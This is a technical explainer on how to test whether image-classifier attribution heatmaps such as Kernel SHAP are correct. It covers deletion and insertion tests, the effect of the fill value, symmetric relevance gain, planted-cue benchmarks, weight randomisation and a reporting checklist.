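A pixel is not highlighted if its estimated score, for the chosen class and fill, is below the threshold. The classifier may still use that pixel. Its score may be low because it matches the fill, because its positive and negative effects cancel, or because it shares credit with many other pixels that contain the same information. On the grid, the half-maximum rule leaves out 14 squares whose scores add up to 0.34, which is more than the highest score of any single square.

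Nearly every score threshold would leave out the grass in the dog photograph. Yet when the dog's body is hidden, the model's confidence passes a cut of 0.45 only if the grass is visible along with the head.

A user can learn more about an unhighlighted area by testing two extra masks. The first hides the whole area at once. If the output drops, the highlighted pixels were not enough on their own. The second shows only that area. If the classifier still recognises the dog, the unhighlighted pixels also contain enough evidence, and the heatmap has marked one of several sufficient parts of the image.

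## Whether a test can show which heatmap is right

Explanations of the same prediction often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a study of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations was below 0.5. Two Kernel SHAP heatmaps of the same photograph can also disagree if they use different fills, regions or random masks.

A heatmap can be right in two senses. Its estimates can be close to the Shapley values for its own fill and players, and those Shapley values can answer the user's question, such as which part of the dog the classifier needs. Even accurate estimates may not answer that question. Researchers have designed many tests for comparing heatmaps, but most give one score that mixes the two senses.

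### Hiding the highest-ranked regions first

The best-known tests are deletion and insertion. Deletion starts with the intact image and hides the players one at a time, from highest score to lowest, running the model after each step until only the fill is left. The deletion score is the model's average output over these runs, or the area under the output curve. A low score is good, because hiding important pixels should lower the output quickly. Insertion starts with the fill and reveals the players in the same order, so a high score is good.

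In the dog photograph from the first section, the Shapley values rank the head first, then the body, then the grass.

| Test and order | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Average of the steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion: head, body, grass | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.17 |
| Deletion: grass, body, head | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.47 |
| Insertion: head, body, grass | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.73 |

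The average deletion score over all six possible orders is 0.31. The Shapley order has the best score of the six on both tests.

Both tests use only the order of the scores, so they can miss large errors in the estimate. The sample of three masks that each showed one region gave the grass a score of 0.10, six times its exact Shapley value. But it ranked the regions correctly, so it gets the same results on both tests as the exact values.

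Sensitivity-n checks the sizes of the scores too. It hides random sets of n pixels and correlates the sum of each set's scores with the resulting drop in the model's output. Like the 2017 digit test, it inherently favours Kernel SHAP.

### The test needs a fill too

The test has to replace each pixel it hides with another value. Suppose a model outputs 0.5 + 0.4p − 0.5q, where p and q are the brightness of two pixels. In the photograph p is 0.9 and q is 0.2, so the output is 0.76. With a black fill, the Shapley values are 0.36 for p and −0.10 for q. With a white fill, they are −0.04 for p and 0.40 for q, which reverses the ranking of the two pixels.

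| Deletion score (lower is better) | Tested with black | Tested with white |
|---|---|---|
| Map made with black, hides p first | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Map made with white, hides q first | 0.68 | 0.38 |

Both maps are exact, and each does better on the test that uses its own fill. This always happens in a linear model. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, give a proof for a zero fill. If the test hides pixel u₁ first, then u₂, and so on through all d pixels, the outputs add up to

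$$d\,f(x)-\sum_{i=1}^{d}(d-i+1)\,w_{u_i}x_{u_i}$$

A pixel hidden early stays hidden, so its effect counts at every later step. The sum is lowest when the test hides pixels in decreasing order of weight times brightness. Integrated gradients, occlusion (which hides one pixel at a time) and RISE all give that order, and so does Kernel SHAP with a zero fill and enough masks.

Picard and colleagues then consider a test that instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each pixel. The best order now depends only on the weights, not on the original brightness. They conclude that saliency, which ranks pixels by the model's gradient, is optimal for this test. The proof seems to have a sign error, because this noise brightens pixels on average and so raises the output wherever the weight is positive. The lowest deletion score therefore comes from reversing saliency's order. Their main point still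 holds, since the best order changes with the fill even when the model and image stay the same.

### Eleven fills on ImageNet

Picard and colleagues also tested real networks. They ranked more than 15 explanation methods by deletion score, using a ResNet-50 and over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and repeated the ranking with 11 fills: zero, the dataset's mean and median colour, the image's own mean colour, a random colour, two kinds of noise, two ways of shuffling pixels and two ways of scrambling the image's frequencies. The ranking changed greatly from one fill to another, so a researcher could make a favoured method look better by choosing the fill. The rankings were equally unstable with a vision transformer.

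Insertion rankings were much steadier on the ResNet-50, but this was because about 80 percent of the insertion score came from images unlike the training data. Picard and colleagues measured how unlike they were by the distance, in the network's internal representation, from each altered image to its nearest training image. Insertion begins with nothing but fill, so methods score well if they quickly make the image look familiar to the network. Deletion got about 80 percent of its score from fairly ordinary images. The steadiness of insertion is worrying because the test depends more than deletion on how the network responds to unusual images, which is the source of missingness bias.

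A good fill for testing should remove information and keep the image natural. None of the 11 fills did both. Those that lowered the network's logits most also moved the images furthest from the training data. For most of the fills checked, the network confidently assigned a class to the fill alone.

Inpainting doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a network recognises a husky by the snow behind it. Whether the test hides the snow or the dog, the inpainter fills the gap with more snow. In one of Picard and colleagues' examples, an orderly mask and a random one led to almost the same reconstructed image, so two very different heatmaps would get similar deletion scores.

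Their solution is to search for an image that produces only zeros at the input to the network's last layer. This image looks different for each network, and it offered a better compromise than the other fills. The circularity remains, because a Shapley map made with this image would have the same advantage on the test as the matching maps in the two-pixel example.

In *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024) tested a constant colour, blur and noise as fills on ImageNet. For a given explanation method, the photographs that scored well with one fill mostly scored well with the others. The rank correlations between fills, calculated for each method and then averaged, were 0.75 to 0.87 for deletion scores and 0.54 to 0.89 for insertion scores. The method with the best score could still differ from one fill to another.

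Settings other than the fill also matter. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* shows that someone can change the outcome of an evaluation through adjustments that look innocent, and proposes ranking the methods across many settings instead of one.

### Subtracting one order from the other

In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) propose running deletion twice, once from the lowest-ranked region up and once from the highest-ranked down, and subtracting the second score from the first. The difference, which they call the symmetric relevance gain, is 0.47 − 0.17 = 0.30 for the dog photograph and averages zero for a random map. Pihlgren and Främling graded their heatmaps in a similar way.

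The subtraction helps because the fill changes how far each test can separate good maps from bad ones. If random hiding gives an average output of 0.31, a good map can score at most 0.31 below that average when the test hides the top regions first, but up to 0.69 above it when the test hides the bottom regions first. A fill that confuses the network lowers the random score, which shrinks the first range and widens the second. The difference between the two scores has a maximum of 1 whatever the fill.

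Blücher and colleagues tested 40 set-ups on 100 ImageNet photographs, combining five fills, four numbers of regions and two versions of ResNet-50. The set-ups gave 17 different rankings of the explanation methods when the top regions were hidden first, and 23 when the bottom regions were hidden first. The combined score gave only seven rankings, which differed mainly in the order of neighbouring or low-ranked methods.

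Picard and colleagues also tried the combined score, with 12 methods and ten fills, and the rankings still depended on the fill. In an appendix they say it is as unstable as deletion and insertion, while their main text says only that it doesn't entirely solve the problem. They think Blücher and colleagues got steadier results because their fills removed less information. Even so, the combined score is a better choice than either order alone.

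### How Shapley maps scored

The same study by Blücher and colleagues offers some of the cleanest evidence on Shapley values for photographs. They divided each image into 25 regions so that the sampled Shapley values would fully converge, so the results mostly reflect the values themselves rather than sampling noise. They used sampled sets of regions without Kernel SHAP's regression, but both methods estimate the same Shapley values.

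When the test used a simple inpainter, Shapley maps made with that inpainter had a combined score of 0.47, and Shapley maps made with the average colour scored 0.40. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output backwards through the network, had the highest score of the other methods, 0.35. Integrated gradients scored 0.23.

They also made Shapley maps with four fills and tested each map with all four. The map with the matching fill came first in three of the four tests and missed first place by 0.0015 in the other. A mismatch worsened the score by at most 0.072. Matching the fill clearly helps, but it doesn't account for the whole lead over other methods in this test.

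That lead disappeared in another test, where Blücher and colleagues filled the hidden regions with a diffusion model, a fill that none of the compared maps had used. They hid the top regions first and measured the improvement over random hiding, which was 0.22 and 0.20 for two Shapley maps and 0.21 for LRP. The test also used only one order of removal, so the new fill may not be the only reason for the smaller gap.

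*IG2* (2024), which introduces a variant of integrated gradients, tested Kernel SHAP on ImageNet with a black fill. The results depended heavily on which test was used.

| Test | Kernel SHAP | Best of seven methods | Kernel SHAP's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a reference map | 0.747 | 0.805 | 2nd |
| Adding the top pixels (higher is better) | 0.561 | 0.656 | 2nd |
| Removing the top pixels (lower is better) | 0.274 | 0.115 | 7th |

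Subtracting the removal score from the addition score would put Kernel SHAP fifth. Redundancy in the photographs could make the two scores disagree, since a patch can be enough for recognition and still be unnecessary when the rest of the image is visible. The reference map isn't a known truth either, because for a network trained on ordinary photographs it can only show where people expect the evidence to be.

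### Images with a planted answer

A test can avoid the fill by using images in which the location of the evidence is known. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, arranged four photographs in a two-by-two mosaic, two from the target class and two from other classes. If a heatmap for "tabby" is right, its positive scores should fall mostly on the two tabby photographs. The map's precision is the share of its positive scores that fall there. Its specificity is the share of the total absolute score on the other two photographs that comes from negative scores.

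One study compared Kernel SHAP, run with 1,500 masks on 64 square regions, with seven other methods on 10,000 ImageNet mosaics. It recommends Kernel SHAP and LRP, with reservations. For ResNet-50, even the best method's average specificity was below 0.6, where 0.5 corresponds to guessing.

A low specificity doesn't prove that the Shapley values are wrong. If a photograph in the mosaic has no effect on the "tabby" output, its true scores are zero, and sampling noise will make about half of the estimates negative. At 23 masks per region, some noise is likely. The network's errors can also lower specificity, since ResNet-50 ranked the target class first in only 63 percent of the mosaics. Nor does a high specificity prove that the values are right, because, as Fresz and colleagues admit, a useless map that highlights a single pixel in the right photograph would score perfectly.

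Other researchers plant the cue before training. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019) pasted objects into scenes and trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. A good heatmap should give the object more credit in the first network than in the second. *Feature salience* (2026) used watermarks and changes in brightness, and concluded that explanations depend more on what stands out in an image than on what is informative for the task. It tested Gradient SHAP with a zero fill. Kernel SHAP doesn't use gradients, so the result may not carry over, but a zero fill also ties Kernel SHAP's scores to brightness.

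Planting a cue in the images isn't enough to show which heatmap is right, because a trained network may not use it. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network that reached 100 percent accuracy without using the objects in the middle of the image, which were meant to matter. They then set all the weights of another network by hand so that it counts pixels of certain colours and outputs the most common colour. Every coloured pixel matters equally, and the background doesn't matter.

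Integrated gradients and occlusion passed the test only when the fill was the true background, a very dark grey with a value of 20 in each colour channel. They failed with pure black. Kernel SHAP was not among the reported methods, but it depends on the fill in much the same way. Nobody knows whether such a neutral colour exists for a real classifier.

Zhang and colleagues also used this network to check the insertion and deletion tests. They compared each test's ranking of explanation methods with a ranking based on the known answer. A second version of the network reacts unpredictably to colours it was not built for, as trained networks often do.

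| Rank correlation with the known answer | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Network ignores unfamiliar colours | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Network reacts to unfamiliar colours | 0.02 | 0.47 |

In the second case, insertion did no better than chance. This supports Picard and colleagues' doubts about insertion, although a network that counts colours is very different from one that recognises dogs.

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses computer-generated birds whose beaks, wings and other parts can be removed cleanly from the scene. Removing a part leaves no grey square, and the change in output shows how much a trained network depends on that part. Gevaert and colleagues paste an adversarial patch, a small pattern designed to change the network's answer, into real photographs. The heatmap should then highlight the patch. Methods with coarse maps, a group in which they include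 Kernel SHAP, tended to do best on this test. But part of the patch may be enough to change the answer, and a simple detector of strong contrasts would also do well.

### Scrambling the network's weights

The randomisation test, which needs no fill of its own and no planted cue, replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers and makes the heatmap again. If the map hardly changes, it can't be showing what the network learned. Gevaert and colleagues count it as a failure if the rank correlation between the two maps is above 0.2 or below −0.2.

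They found that the result can depend on the data. XRAI, a method that scores whole regions, passed on handwritten digits but failed on other datasets. They also cite work showing that noisy maps have an advantage. This seriously weakens the test for Kernel SHAP, because two maps of pure sampling noise have a correlation near zero. A run with Captum's default of 25 masks could therefore pass easily even if its heatmap is worthless. The test can expose a bad method, but a pass doesn't settle either of the two questions.

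### Comparing the estimate with exact values

It is easier to test whether an estimate is close to its own Shapley value, because the exact value can be computed when there are few enough regions. Twelve regions, for example, need only 4,096 masks. The user computes the exact values once, runs Kernel SHAP on the same regions with fewer masks, and measures the largest error and the changes in rank. Both calculations use the same fill, so the user doesn't need to judge it.

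Close agreement with the exact scores on 12 regions doesn't guarantee it on 50, even with the same number of masks per region. For the artificial classifier from the section on sampling noise, which switches on when half the regions are visible, 43 masks per region give a standard error of roughly 40 percent of a region's score with 12 regions but over 90 percent with 50. For maps of single pixels, no exact scores are available for comparison. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) used Kernel SHAP on tabular data, but grouped the pixels of its images because there were too many subsets to approximate accurately. With more than about 20 regions or pixels, users have to rely on repeated runs and standard errors.

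Even perfect agreement does not answer the second question. To find out whether the network's output depends on the empty left side of a handwritten 3, for example, the user has to change that area, preferably with several different fills, and look at the output. One such experiment on the image being explained may be more useful than a method's average rank on ImageNet.

### What a published map should state

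Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that authors should publish them with every heatmap. Their July 2026 survey proposes a ten-item reporting checklist built around five choices: the value function, the reference, the path, the perturbation distribution and the conservation rule. The path and the conservation rule mainly concern methods that use gradients or pass scores back through the network. For Kernel SHAP, the output scale and the fill set the value function and the reference, and the perturbation distribution corresponds to how the software draws masks.

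The table applies this to a Kernel SHAP map of a dog photograph, with invented settings. It also includes the display, because the threshold can change what readers see as much as the fill does.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Model, class and output scale | ResNet-50, "dog", probability |
| Fill, and where the code applies it | Mid-grey, before normalisation |
| Output for the photograph and for the fill | 0.90 and 0.10 |
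| Players | 50 superpixels, with the segmentation settings |
| Masks | 20,000, drawn in opposite pairs, with the random seed |
| Software and feature selection | Library version, selection turned off |
| Sampling error | Largest standard error 0.003 |
| Display | Red and blue scale from −0.15 to 0.15, no threshold |

Authors who use a background set should also say how many images it contains and how they chose them. Anyone who reports a deletion or insertion score should give the fill used in the test, the order of removal and the score of a random map. A second score, computed with a fill that was not used to make the map, would show how much of the result depends on the match between the test's fill and the map's.
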